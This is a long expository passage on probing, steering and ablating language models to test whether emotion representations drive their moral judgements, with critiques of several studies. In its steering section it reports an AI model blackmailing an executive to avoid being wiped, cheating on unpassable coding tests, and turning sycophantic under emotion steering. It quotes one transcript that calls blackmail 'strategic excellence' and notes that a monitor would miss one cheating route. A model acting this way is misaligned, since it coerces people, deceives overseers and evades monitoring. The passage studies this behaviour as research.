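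However, the base rate that matters for attribution is how often the probe fires on verdicts that emotion did not drive, and ordinary text can't provide it. Measuring it requires knowing which verdicts emotion did drive. One way to find out is to weaken the emotion vector while the model judges a few hundred dilemmas and record which verdicts change. The probe's hit rate and false-alarm rate on those cases would replace the invented 80% and 40%, at least for the same model and similar dilemmas. The probe could then help identify emotion-driven verdicts in cases where nobody has time to intervene.

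A higher starting probability also helps. If horror were already 60% likely to have driven a verdict, the same imperfect probe would raise that to 75%. Poldrack suggested raising the starting probability with converging behavioural evidence, citing the response times in Greene's study, which later turned out to be an artefact. The advice is still sound, but the behavioural evidence needs as much scrutiny as the probe.

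The last improvement is to use readings to test competing theories. Henson (2006) described a "forward inference", in which theories predict qualitatively different patterns of activity and researchers use the data to choose between them. Suppose one theory holds that horror drives a model's refusals to push, and another that the model applies a rule against killing. The first predicts that, among dilemmas with the same rule violation and the same number of lives at stake, the model will refuse more often when the horror reading before the verdict is higher, while the second predicts no such relationship.

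Researchers should choose the probe, layer and word position before anyone sees the new verdicts, because with 171 vectors and dozens of layers available, they will almost always find something that fits. The probe should also predict verdicts better than a rating of how gruesome the text is, made by people or another model. If adding the horror reading to that rating doesn't improve the prediction, the probe has probably detected only the story's content. If it does, horror becomes a much better candidate for an intervention.

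## Steering judgements by changing internal activity

A probe for horror might predict a model's refusals only because it responds to the same features of the story that cause them. To test whether the model's representation of horror affects its verdict, a researcher can strengthen or weaken that representation while the model runs and see whether the verdict changes. Steering the model this way leaves the prompt unchanged, whereas editing the prompt usually changes several things at once.

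### Adding a direction to an activation

To steer a model, researchers replace the activation h at a chosen layer and word position with

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for the concept, scaled to a length of 1, and α is the steering strength. A positive α adds the concept and a negative α subtracts it. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, (30, 40), and the direction for fear were (1, 0), steering with α = 5 would change the activation to (35, 40). The later layers would then compute the answer from the new activation.

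The length of (30, 40) is 50, so this change is a tenth of the activation's length. That fraction is more informative than α because activations are much longer in some models than in others. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, used α = 60 in one model and α = 2 in another, and calculated that both changes were about 0.14 of the activation's length.

A large enough push in any direction can change an answer, so a steering experiment needs equally large pushes in random directions as a control. In one of Shi's tests, a direction for how a moral question is framed shifted the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.7 on average, while two random directions shifted them by 0.8 and 0.6. Each random push had over a third of the effect, and two random directions are too few to estimate well how much such effects vary.

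Beating random directions doesn't show that a steering vector is specific to its concept. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) tested vectors for Kantian ethics, a deontological theory, and act utilitarianism, a consequentialist one, against ten random vectors in three open models. The experimenters chose the eight main test situations by a fixed rule before seeing any results, and repeated the main test on two further sets. The vectors for the two theories were interchangeable. A comparison with random directions can't reveal this problem, because both vectors might beat them just by making a model more inclined to write about ethics. The best control for a fear vector is therefore a vector for something similar, such as sadness or danger.

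Researchers should also test several steering strengths, both positive and negative. Adding a concept and subtracting it should have opposite effects, whereas damage to the model tends to have similar effects in both directions.

Finally, researchers should check whether steering harms performance on unrelated tasks. Sauter and Schirmer built vectors from their consequentialist, emotional and relational details and ran standard tests of knowledge, language and moral judgement at eleven steering strengths. Accuracy on the knowledge and language tests fell at extreme strengths. On the moral test, strong steering with the consequentialist and emotional vectors also reduced accuracy, while the relational vector had little effect. However, accuracy on the commonsense morality part of that test was highest at large positive strengths of all three vectors. Because all three produced this improvement,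 it probably has little to do with emotion or consequences in particular.

### What Claude would rather do

Sofroniew and colleagues first steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences among the 64 activities they had scored with Elo ratings. They divided the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector only on the words that named activities in one half. The model then chose between activities as before. The "blissful" vector raised the average rating of the steered activities by 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would have a 77% chance after gaining 212 points and a 15% chance after losing 303.

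The researchers tested 35 emotion vectors. The more closely a vector's reading had matched the model's preferences without steering, the more adding that vector raised those preferences (the correlation was 0.85). This is good evidence that something the vectors encode affects the model's choices. Pleasantness seems to explain much of the effect, since vectors for emotions that another model rated as pleasant mostly correlated more positively with preference.

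The comparison of layers shows why probes can't replace interventions. The probes for "blissful" and "hostile" predicted preferences about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

The steering strength of 0.5, half the typical length of an activation, makes this result harder to interpret. When the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people under "blissful" steering, it still refused at a strength of 0.1. At 0.3 it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about spreading happiness. Some of the 212-point gain may therefore come from the model failing to process what the activity was, rather than from a stronger preference for it. Without steering, the "blissful" readings on the 64 activities ran from about −0.02 to 0.04. If those readings are on the same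 scale as the steering strength, the experiment added more than ten times the largest of them.

*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, published on a personal website, tried to repeat the study on a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, and otherwise kept closely to the original method. The correlation between the probe results and the steering effects was stronger than in Claude (0.962) but had the opposite sign. This is puzzling, because an emotion that functions like pleasure should make an activity more attractive. The website describes the result as confirming a robust causal structure. It does suggest that the vectors affect the model's choices, but a prediction about affective drivers has to include the direction of the effect.

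### Blackmail and cheating

For the experiments on misconduct, Sofroniew and colleagues again used the earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with much weaker steering, between −0.1 and +0.1. In one version of the blackmail scenario, the assistant Alex learns at 4:53 pm that the company will wipe it at 5 pm and that only Kyle can stop this. Alex has also discovered that Kyle is having an affair.

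They also steered the model on the programming tasks that it couldn't pass honestly. One task required a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than is realistically possible. The numbers in each test list happened to be evenly spaced, so the model could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists. The table gives the results at a steering strength of 0.05.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
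|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the rate of cheating was about 5% when the researchers subtracted desperation at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% when they added it at the same strength. The rate was about 65% when they subtracted calm and about 10% when they added it. The pattern was fairly consistent across the tasks.

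These are the strongest results in the study. The model read the same text in every condition, unlike in the comparison between six versions of the blackmail prompt. General damage to the model can't easily explain why adding a vector raises misconduct and subtracting it lowers it. But the results in the table are less independent than they seem, because the "calm" vector makes the word "desperate" less likely, so steering towards calm is probably partly steering away from desperation.

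Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector lowered the blackmail rate. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that pleasantness or unpleasantness alone doesn't drive blackmail, which seems right. It is also possible that any moderate push away from the model's normal state makes it less likely to carry out a multi-step plan. Adding random vectors of the same size would test this.

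Steering with anger raised the blackmail rate up to a strength of about 0.025, then lowered it. At 0.1, Alex told the whole company about the affair and so lost any leverage over Kyle. The researchers attribute the decline to anger disrupting planning. The decline also depends on the measure, since exposing the affair is harmful but isn't blackmail. The same thing happened when they strongly subtracted calm. A count of all harmful responses might well have risen steadily with anger, so researchers should choose an outcome measure that includes the most extreme behaviour.

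Subtracting the nervousness vector also raised the blackmail rate. The model then sounded confident and showed few moral reservations, whereas unsteered runs that ended in blackmail usually included some ethical concern. In one transcript it argued that the threat was "ethically justified" and called the use of leverage "strategic excellence". The result resembles Greene's account, in which a negative emotional response holds people back from causing harm. The researchers changed only the nervousness vector, and the model's written reasons changed along with its decision, which shows how an affective driver can come before a deliberative one.

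On the list task, the model steered towards desperation detected the even spacing of the numbers, checked ten of them and applied the formula, with no clear signs of emotion in its text. When the researchers steered the model away from calm instead, its text used capitals and included a question about whether it was "supposed to CHEAT". Both interventions led to cheating every time, so a monitor that looked for emotional language would have caught only the second.

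Adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" direction made the model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users when it shouldn't, and subtracting them made it harsher. When one user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and faulty memory. With "loving" added, it told the user not to fear their "gift". Steering with an emotion can therefore change the model's judgements about facts as well as its choices.

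### An emotion or a sense of urgency

The "desperate" vector comes from stories in which characters usually have good reason for despair, such as a bounced rent cheque or a lost career. Adding it makes words such as "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. It might therefore induce something in the model that functions as an emotion, or it might give it the information that time and options are running out. In the second case, the model could arrive at blackmail by ordinary reasoning, because a threat seems more necessary when nothing else can work. Steering adds whatever the vector represents, so it doesn't answer Peiris's objection that emotion vectors may represent kinds of situation.

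Some results suggest that the vector doesn't add made-up facts. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked a steered model "What just happened?", it replied, as usual, that it had no information, and didn't invent events from the stories. In the blackmail scenario, the unsteered model knew that the wipe was about seven minutes away and that Kyle had sole control, then decided that none of the emails needed a reply from it. In one run steered towards desperation, the model listed the same facts but called the wipe "certain death". It considered reasoning with Kyle but dismissed the idea because it had no leverage and no time.

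In that example, steering seems to have changed how much the deadline mattered and how promising the alternatives looked, but not the deadline itself. This compares single transcripts, so it's only suggestive. It also doesn't fully separate emotion from belief, because Goldenberg and Gross count interpreting a situation in light of one's concerns among the functions of emotion. The distinction still matters in practice, because if the vector works by distorting the model's estimate of its options, correcting that estimate should remove the effect.

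Researchers could test whether steering changes the model's beliefs by asking the steered model how many minutes remain, who else could help, and how likely an honest appeal is to succeed. If it gives the same answers as the unsteered model, a changed belief is a poor explanation for the effect of steering. They could also build one vector from stories about calm people under severe time pressure, such as surgeons, and another from stories about desperate people with no deadline, then steer with each. If only the desperation vector raises the blackmail rate, urgency alone isn't enough to raise it. The programming tasks already give some reason to doubt that urgency in the narrow sense fully explains the effect, since the model faced repeated failure there but no threat to itself.

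Steering can also help separate the model's own functional emotion from its representation of someone else's. Sofroniew and colleagues greeted the model with "Hi, Claude." and added a vector for either the speaker's emotion or the other party's. With the speaker's fear, the model said it didn't know what to do and asked for help. With the other party's fear, it reassured the user that they were safe. Some steered replies were garbled, a sign that the steering was too strong, but the contrast is still informative. A researcher studying the bridge case could use the same method to test whether a refusal depends on fear attributed to the model or to the victim.

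### Steering moral concerns

The experiments on Claude mostly concern preferences and conduct. Other researchers have steered directions for moral concepts and measured moral opinions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop. According to this theory, human morality has several partly distinct concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

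Yu and colleagues collected about 200 short scenarios for each concern and for violations of mere convention. To get a direction for each concern, they subtracted the average activation on contrasting scenarios from the average activation on that concern's scenarios. They then steered 14 models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters along these directions while the models filled in a questionnaire based on the same theory. Seven of the models were only pretrained, and the other seven were their post-trained versions.

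In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, adding the direction raised the model's score for that concern, subtracting it lowered the score, and the change was close to proportional to the strength. General ability, measured with a standard knowledge test, held up as long as the strength was at most 0.2 times the activation's typical length. These are good controls, but the figure of 68 out of 70 is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer for each model by how regularly the scores responded to steering.

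The models differed a lot in how responsive they were to steering. In the four Qwen pairs, the version with only pretraining was about two to four times as responsive as the post-trained one. Post-training made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B more responsive, Mistral by a factor of about 20.

The researchers also steered with patterns from sparse autoencoders instead of the full directions. In 17 of 20 combinations, steering with the ten patterns most closely aligned with a concern had a larger effect than steering with the full direction. In one model, the patterns for care included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress. Steering them separately would help show whether a model condemns harm because it represents injury, distress or both.

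Yu and colleagues present the steering results as evidence of a causal link between the model's representations and its moral outputs. The results support this, but they don't show how the model reaches a judgement, including whether a moral concern functions as an emotion or as a reason. Steering with a direction for authority could raise scores on questions about authority by making the topic more prominent, by making the model approve of obedience, or by activating the idea of a person who would agree. Steering also changed answers to questionnaires about general values and political ideology. For example, directions for loyalty, authority and sanctity made answers more conservative, as the psychological literature would predict. But a model that had learned only which opinions tend to go together in human writing would show the same pattern.

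### A claimed double dissociation

Shi makes a claim closer to dual-process theory, reporting a double dissociation between one direction for whether a moral question is about rules or consequences and another for whether the act is acceptable.

Shi built questions from everyday scenarios in three existing collections. Half of the questions asked about a rule ("Given the social rule that..., is this action acceptable?") and half about outcomes ("Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved, is this action acceptable?"). Within each half, the source's correct answer was "acceptable" for half of the questions and "unacceptable" for the rest. The main dataset had 1,200 questions, 720 of them for training. Shi recorded each model's activation at the last word of the prompt and trained one classifier to identify the framing (rule or outcomes) and another to identify the correct answer.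 Each classifier supplied a direction in the model's activation space.

The table gives the correlations between these directions and the labels in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models.

| Model | Framing direction and framing | Framing direction and answer | Answer direction and answer | The two directions with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
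| Llama | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

The near-zero correlations are less impressive than they look because they follow largely from the design. Rule questions and outcome questions had equally many "acceptable" answers, so the framing gives no information about the answer. A classifier that identifies the framing well will therefore be almost uncorrelated with the answer, however the model uses either one. A researcher could get the same pattern by asking questions in French and English, with equally many "acceptable" answers in each language.

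The high correlations are also weak evidence, because they appear to have been measured on the 720 training questions, and each activation contains at least 3,584 numbers. With more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Both classifiers were also perfect on new questions from the same sources, which is better evidence. But the questions followed fixed templates, so simply counting words and word pairs was also enough to identify the framing perfectly there.

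Shi therefore wrote 32 new questions with different phrasing. The framing classifier identified 19 of them correctly (59.4%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A detector based on a hand-picked list of keywords scored 75%. The word-count baseline fell to 50% and the word-pair baseline to 43.8%. The framing classifier beat the word-count baseline, the stronger of these two, by three questions. Shi reports this gap as 0.156, which is the gap to the word-pair baseline.

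Even if the directions were as separate as they look, a double dissociation requires two outcomes, and Shi measured only one, the log-odds of "acceptable". In Qwen, adding the framing direction at α = 60 raised these log-odds by 2.2 on average for questions whose correct answer was "acceptable", a large effect for a direction that is supposed to be unrelated to the verdict. The answer direction had a smaller effect. It raised the log-odds by 1.1 for rule questions and lowered them by 0.4 for outcome questions, although a direction for the verdict should move both the same way.

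One reason may be that the answer direction doesn't represent the model's verdict. Shi trained it on the answers the sources considered correct, and the classifier identified these perfectly on the test questions. Qwen's own answers matched them only 61% of the time, so the activations contained information about the expected answer that the model often didn't use.

Shi also reports two different effects for what appears to be the same intervention. In the main results, it raised the log-odds by 2.0 for rule questions whose correct answer was "acceptable". In a comparison of layers, the same direction at the same layer and strength lowered them by 1.1. Both results can be right only if the conditions differed, and this should be cleared up before anyone builds on the steering results.

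One behavioural test used ten scenarios from the new questions, each with a rule-framed and an outcome-framed version that had opposite correct answers. In one scenario, a doctor with a single dose of medicine must choose between a child and an elderly patient who was first on the list. Adding the framing direction raised Qwen's accuracy on the rule versions from 40% to 70% and changed none of its answers on the outcome versions. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have affected both.

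This argument is weak. The log-odds in the outcome versions also rose, by 2.6 on average, and Shi suggests that the answers stayed the same because the model was already very confident. In that case, the push may have been equally strong in both versions and only the starting points differed, as with a 99% answer and a 60% answer. Three changed answers out of ten are also very little evidence, as Shi acknowledges. The 95% interval for the 70% runs from 35% to 91%.

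Shi's last argument that the two directions are independent is based on the order in which they are added. If they use separate processes, adding one and then the other should have nearly the same effect as adding them in reverse. Order mattered less for these two directions than for most of 100 random pairs, but it mattered as little for about eight of those pairs. This evidence is suggestive at best, though Shi reports it as highly significant.

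Shi describes the framing direction as sensitivity to the style of moral question, not as internalised moral reasoning, and therefore avoids the terms "deontological" and "utilitarian". Shi also reports that readings on this direction had no relation to how the model reasoned when the prompt was neutral (r = −0.056). This is probably the most important result for attribution, because a direction that responds to how a question is asked, but not to how the model reasons about it, is a poor candidate for a deliberative driver. Steering also shifted answers about as much as rewriting an outcome question as a rule question did, which fits this reading.

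No part of the experiment measured or manipulated emotion, so even a flawless dissociation between rules and consequences wouldn't separate affective from deliberative drivers.

### Emotion and moral reasoning in the same models

In the 2026 workshop paper *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues compared emotion vectors with a moral-reasoning vector. They extracted both with the same method and tested them on the Wahl-O-Mat, an online questionnaire that helps German voters compare their views with those of political parties.

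Qwen-2.5-7B gave a fixed answer to 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B to 95%, so steering had little to change. In the third model, Mistral-7B, vectors for pleasant emotions moved answers on individual policies to the left, and vectors for unpleasant emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of parties didn't change in any of the 84 steering conditions.

The moral-reasoning vector contrasted deontological with consequentialist thinking. In Mistral-7B, it shifted answers to moral questions in the expected direction (p = 0.011) but had no comparable effect on political answers. In Gemma-2-9B, it had no effect even on moral questions.

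The emotion vectors moved political answers in one model, while the moral-reasoning vector moved moral ones. This is partial evidence for a double dissociation, which would also require the emotion vectors to leave moral answers mostly unchanged. The moral vector may also have been too weak to affect political answers. The political shift needn't come from anything like a mood, because vectors for pleasant emotions could make a model more likely to agree with whatever it reads. That would look like a shift to the left if agreeing with the statements more often counts as left-wing. Rewording each statement to say the opposite would test this.

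The study is still a useful model for later work because it checked each vector on its intended task before using it elsewhere and reported where that check failed. Its results also show why researchers should look at specific judgements as well as overall scores. Someone who recorded only the ranking of parties would have concluded that emotion vectors have no political effect.

### Why a successful push doesn't explain an ordinary verdict

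If steering changes a verdict, the added activity is sufficient to change it, at least at that strength and in that context. The activity is necessary if the verdict would have been different without it. Attribution usually depends on necessity, because the question is what produced the verdict the model actually gave. When added desperation raises the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, it explains the additional cases, but the original 22% might have a different cause.

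The result for subtraction is more relevant. Steering away from desperation lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to zero, which suggests that desperation contributed to the unsteered cases. But subtracting a fixed amount can do more than remove the desperation that was there. If a model's activation contains 2 units of desperation, subtracting 5 leaves −3, which may act like an opposite emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues saw this when they subtracted sadness in a short dialogue about a man grieving for his grandmother, and he said he was glad and "really excited". Steering away from desperation may likewise have added composure, which could prevent blackmail whatever had caused it.

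Shi tried removing the framing and answer directions from Qwen instead of subtracting a fixed amount, and found almost no selective effect. Shi accepts that this doesn't prove the directions are necessary, and suggests that the model encodes the same information in several places. That may be true, but the result is equally compatible with the directions playing no part in ordinary verdicts, even though large artificial changes along them can alter verdicts.

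Researchers can narrow this gap by using interventions of a realistic size. In the blackmail study, prompt versions that led to more blackmail also tended to have higher "desperate" readings before the reply began. An experimenter could run a high-blackmail version and set its "desperate" reading, at each word of the reply, to the average from a low-blackmail version. If the blackmail rate fell to that of the low-blackmail version, the natural difference in desperation would account for the difference in behaviour. If the rate barely changed, something else in the prompts would be responsible for the difference, though desperation could still influence blackmail when artificially strengthened.

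## Removing parts of a model

Steering can show that a direction is enough to change a verdict. Ablation, the counterpart of a brain lesion, tests whether the model needs the direction by removing it, or the components that produce it, from the computation. If a model still refuses to push someone off the bridge after researchers remove the components that represent horror, horror was probably not necessary for the refusal. If the answer changes, those components mattered, but researchers still have to find out what they contributed.

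### Ways of removing a part

In each layer of a language model, attention heads bring information from earlier words to the current one, and feed-forward neurons then transform the result at each word separately. Researchers can remove a head, a neuron, some of the weights that connect them, or a direction in the activations.

The simplest way to remove a part of a model is to set its output to zero. However, zero may be an unusual value for that part, and the later layers may never have received it before. Researchers therefore often replace the output with its average over many texts, which removes what the part contributed to a particular text but keeps its usual level.

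To remove a direction v of length 1, researchers subtract exactly as much of it as the activation contains:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the fear direction (1, 0) from the activation (30, 40) in the steering example gives (0, 40). Removal always sets the fear reading to zero, so it can't overshoot as steering can. But if the reading averages 20 on ordinary text, zero is further from normal than 30 was, and a researcher who wants to remove only the unusual fear should set the reading to 20.

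*Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how models conflate different kinds of good, subtracted a morality direction twice because removing it once did not give reliable results. Subtracting twice reverses the component along that direction, so (30, 40) would become (−30, 40). The model's moral ratings then matched the reference ratings less well. This doesn't show that the model needed the original direction, because subtracting twice has the same problem as steering that overshoots.

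### The parts behind emotional expression

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, searched a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that produce anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise and disgust. They gave the model 480 short accounts of everyday events, written without emotion words, and told it to reply to each one in each emotion. They then subtracted the average over the six emotions, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with their stories, to get a direction for each emotion at each layer.

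A neuron adds a fixed pattern to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is, so the researchers could calculate how far each neuron pushed the activation towards an emotion's direction. They tested the attention heads by silencing them one at a time and measuring how much of the direction was left.

The researchers then zeroed the highest-ranked neurons in every layer while the model replied to new events. The emotion score, which adds up the strength of the direction over all layers, fell sharply when they removed two to four neurons per layer, but removing 128 lowered it hardly any further. Removing attention heads produced the same pattern, while removing random neurons or heads had a negligible effect. Adding activity to selected components made the model sound emotional without any instruction. In the most refined version, the reply had the intended tone 99.65% of the time.

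The evidence from adding activity is stronger than the evidence from removing it. The researchers chose the neurons because they pushed along the emotion's direction, then measured that same direction after silencing them, so the reading in a neuron's own layer had to fall. Evidence that the replies stopped sounding angry would be more informative, but the ablation experiments measured only the internal score. The model was also following an instruction to sound angry, and the components it uses to write angry prose on request could differ from any that let anger affect a judgement.

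Other ablation studies of emotion don't measure moral judgement either. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) removed sparse autoencoder features and measured how well models infer emotions. About 250 features per model accounted for a substantial part of the effect. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares removing a whole set of emotion directions with removing equally many random ones, and its main outcome is accuracy at classifying text. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) comes closer to judgement, reporting that steering with emotion shifts the criterion a model uses to assess hazards, but whether a scene is dangerous is not a moral question.

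No published study seems to have removed the emotion-related parts of a language model and then measured its moral judgements, so there is no model equivalent yet of Koenigs's patients, who had emotional deficits and were more approving of harm.

### The parts behind moral answers

In the lesion study closest to this question, *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) selected attention heads by their effect on moral verdicts. They examined 14 open models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, using pairs of phrases that differ by a word or two, such as "comforting" and "mocking" a crying child. They copied each head's output from the model's run on the morally better phrase into its run on the worse one and measured how much the answer changed. In each model, they kept the ten heads whose effect on moral answers most clearly exceeded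 their effect on neutral ones.

They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs, which five people had rated without knowing the purpose of the study. Some pairs concerned standards other than morality, such as prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), manners, taste and evidence. In prompts ending in "is morally", replacing the ten heads' output with its average reduced the model's preference for the better version by a median of 23% for moral pairs and 28% for the others. On 400 scenarios from a published ethics benchmark, the same replacement reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

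The heads therefore matter for moral answers, but they are not specifically moral. A researcher who had tested only moral pairs would have mistaken them for a "moral circuit". Comparing moral prompts with neutral ones is also a weak test, because 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B had a larger effect on the moral prompts.

Liga and colleagues also wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads carried the same share of the effect on these pairs as on pairs about conduct. The heads may therefore represent good and bad in general, which could be close to the pleasantness axis that other researchers found in emotion vectors. Liga and colleagues did not measure emotion, but someone could test this possibility by removing the ten heads and checking whether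 the emotion readings change.

Smaller lesions were more selective. In Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers set the 25 neurons per layer that best separated moral from other pairs to their average values. The preference fell by 9% on new moral pairs and by 1% on pairs about other standards. This selective effect appeared in four of the 14 models, and only when the word "morally" was absent. It suggests that some models have a small component of moral judgement that is separate from general evaluation.

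### Damage to language

The best-developed lesion work on language models concerns their language abilities. Neurologists have long studied types of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, for example, speech is effortful and ungrammatical, while in Wernicke's it is fluent but makes little sense.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one part of one layer. The lesioned models then answered 20 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each answer for 21 symptoms from a test battery.

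Lesions to attention parts caused at least one symptom in 57% of answers, and lesions to feed-forward parts did so in 59%. Feed-forward damage led more often to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage led more often to problems with fluency and word form. This difference in symptoms was reliable across model families but small, at about 4 percentage points over the whole symptom profile and 8 when the lesion destroyed the part completely.

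The match with human aphasia was loose. Roll and colleagues used the same battery to score 6,000 responses from people, most of whom had aphasia. Meaning was unclear in 45% of the human responses and 14% of the models' answers, while the models got stuck in repetition far more often (43% against 11%). Some of that repetition arose because the researchers had the models always pick the most probable next word. Human symptoms also cluster into syndromes, which the models' symptoms hardly did. In a subset that clinicians had annotated, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model texts.

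In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained copies of two models on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and identified the units that contributed most to that training. They then destroyed up to 2% of those units in the original models. These lesions lowered scores on a text version of a clinical aphasia test more than random lesions of the same size.

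That shows the chosen units matter for language, but the clinical score is a single measure of severity, so a model can lose points on it without resembling any type of patient. The strongest evidence of resemblance came from the copies trained on patients' speech, not from the lesioned models. A classifier recognised the right type in 80% to 95% of those copies' outputs. For the lesioned models, the researchers mainly offer examples, such as a reply of "Yes" to "How are you today?". In the model with a conventional architecture, the two kinds of lesion led to similar final scores. Roll and colleagues measured the symptoms separately, which makes their negative result more convincing than this positive one.

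An experimenter can also search for a lesion that produces a chosen pattern. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that removes attention heads until a classifier labels the model's story as aphasic, or as typical of Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. It succeeded in 38 of 42 attempts, and human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels. But a search that stops only when it finds Broca-like speech shows that removing some set of heads can produce it, not that those heads handle grammar. A search for a lesion that makes a model approve of the push would have the same weakness.

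### How damage misleads

Removing part of a model can change its answer just by breaking the model. In *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a case study of Google's Gemma 3 12B, the model blackmailed an executive in about two thirds of runs. The author took a direction that predicted this choice and removed it from every layer. Blackmail fell to zero, but every output was gibberish. Removing random directions also broke the model in three of five attempts. The direction that predicted blackmail represented the decision rather than an emotion. The author steered the model with a desperation direction but did not remove it.

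Removing part of a model can disrupt it in ways that are harder to spot than gibberish. It can put the model into states that never arose in training, where its behaviour may be weak evidence of how the removed part normally works. Roll and colleagues describe their lesions as a stress test for this reason. They got very similar results when they replaced weights with their averages instead of zeros, which makes the problem less of a concern but doesn't rule it out.

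Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components partly make up for missing attention heads, and that the extent of this repair varies between inputs. A lesion study can therefore underestimate how much a part contributes, or produce a false dissociation. Suppose a component contributes equally to verdicts about the push and the switch, but later layers restore 80% of its contribution in the switch case and only 20% in the push case. The lesion would seem to affect the push verdict specifically.

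The effects of damage may be harder to detect in larger models. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after destroying part of a single layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, and saw symptoms only when they damaged several layers at once. A null result from one small lesion is therefore weak evidence that a part plays no role. This applies to Shi's finding that removing the framing and answer directions had almost no selective effect.

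Neuroscientists have dealt with redundancy by combining lesions. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of its motor cortex predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which silencing one half briefly disturbed this activity, which then recovered. When the experimenters silenced both halves, it did not recover in time. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the experimenters could not have learned by silencing only one half.

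Compensation can also take time. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain song region disrupts singing at once, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The bird can sing without the region, but the sudden loss disturbs other regions that normally receive its signals, and these need time to adjust. Ablation in a language model resembles sudden silencing because the remaining weights have no chance to adapt, whereas in most patient studies the brain has had time to adjust. To test whether a model could judge without a component, an experimenter could remove the component, retrain the model briefly on ordinary text, and test it again.

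### What a microprocessor lesion finds

Even a clean and lasting lesion effect doesn't show what the missing part did. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying the methods of neuroscience to a device that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, from the chip family used in the Atari games console, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

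*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated MOS 6502 chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still started. A little under half of the removals made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. The remaining few hundred stopped only one or two games, from which a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong.

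Each transistor forms part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, and any program may use it, so no transistor is specific to one game. One game happened to need a particular circuit at start-up and the other two did not. With a fourth game, the apparent specialisation might disappear. Liga and colleagues ran a similar check when they tested their "moral" heads on manners and camping trips.

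Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. A part is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. To establish its role, a researcher has to name the operation it performs and predict what else should follow, such as which later quantities should change and which should not. If removing a component makes a model approve of the push, the component might represent horror, but it might also track who touches whom, or whether a harm is a means or a side effect. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from the removal alone.

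*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) tested a prediction of this kind about picture naming. The study added noise to the weights of LLaVA, a model that processes images and text, and compared its naming errors with those of 88 patients on the same 175 pictures. The model has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, so the researchers predicted that its errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", would occur on the pictures that patients also found hard, while two error types that depend on sound would not. Six of the eight response categories matched (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50) and the two sound-based ones did not (0.11 and 0.08). The original prediction left two of the six open, and the correlations are modest. Still, a correct prediction about where the match should fail is better evidence about function than a general resemblance.

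### A lesion experiment on emotion and deliberation

An experiment on moral verdicts should select the components to remove without using any moral dilemmas. The emotion set could contain the heads and neurons that represent horror when a model reads gruesome passages in which nobody has to make a choice. The comparison set could contain those it needs for weighing quantities in dull decisions, such as which of two warehouses to save from a flood when one holds more crates. Because moral verdicts weren't used to select either set, a later effect on them can't be a product of the selection.

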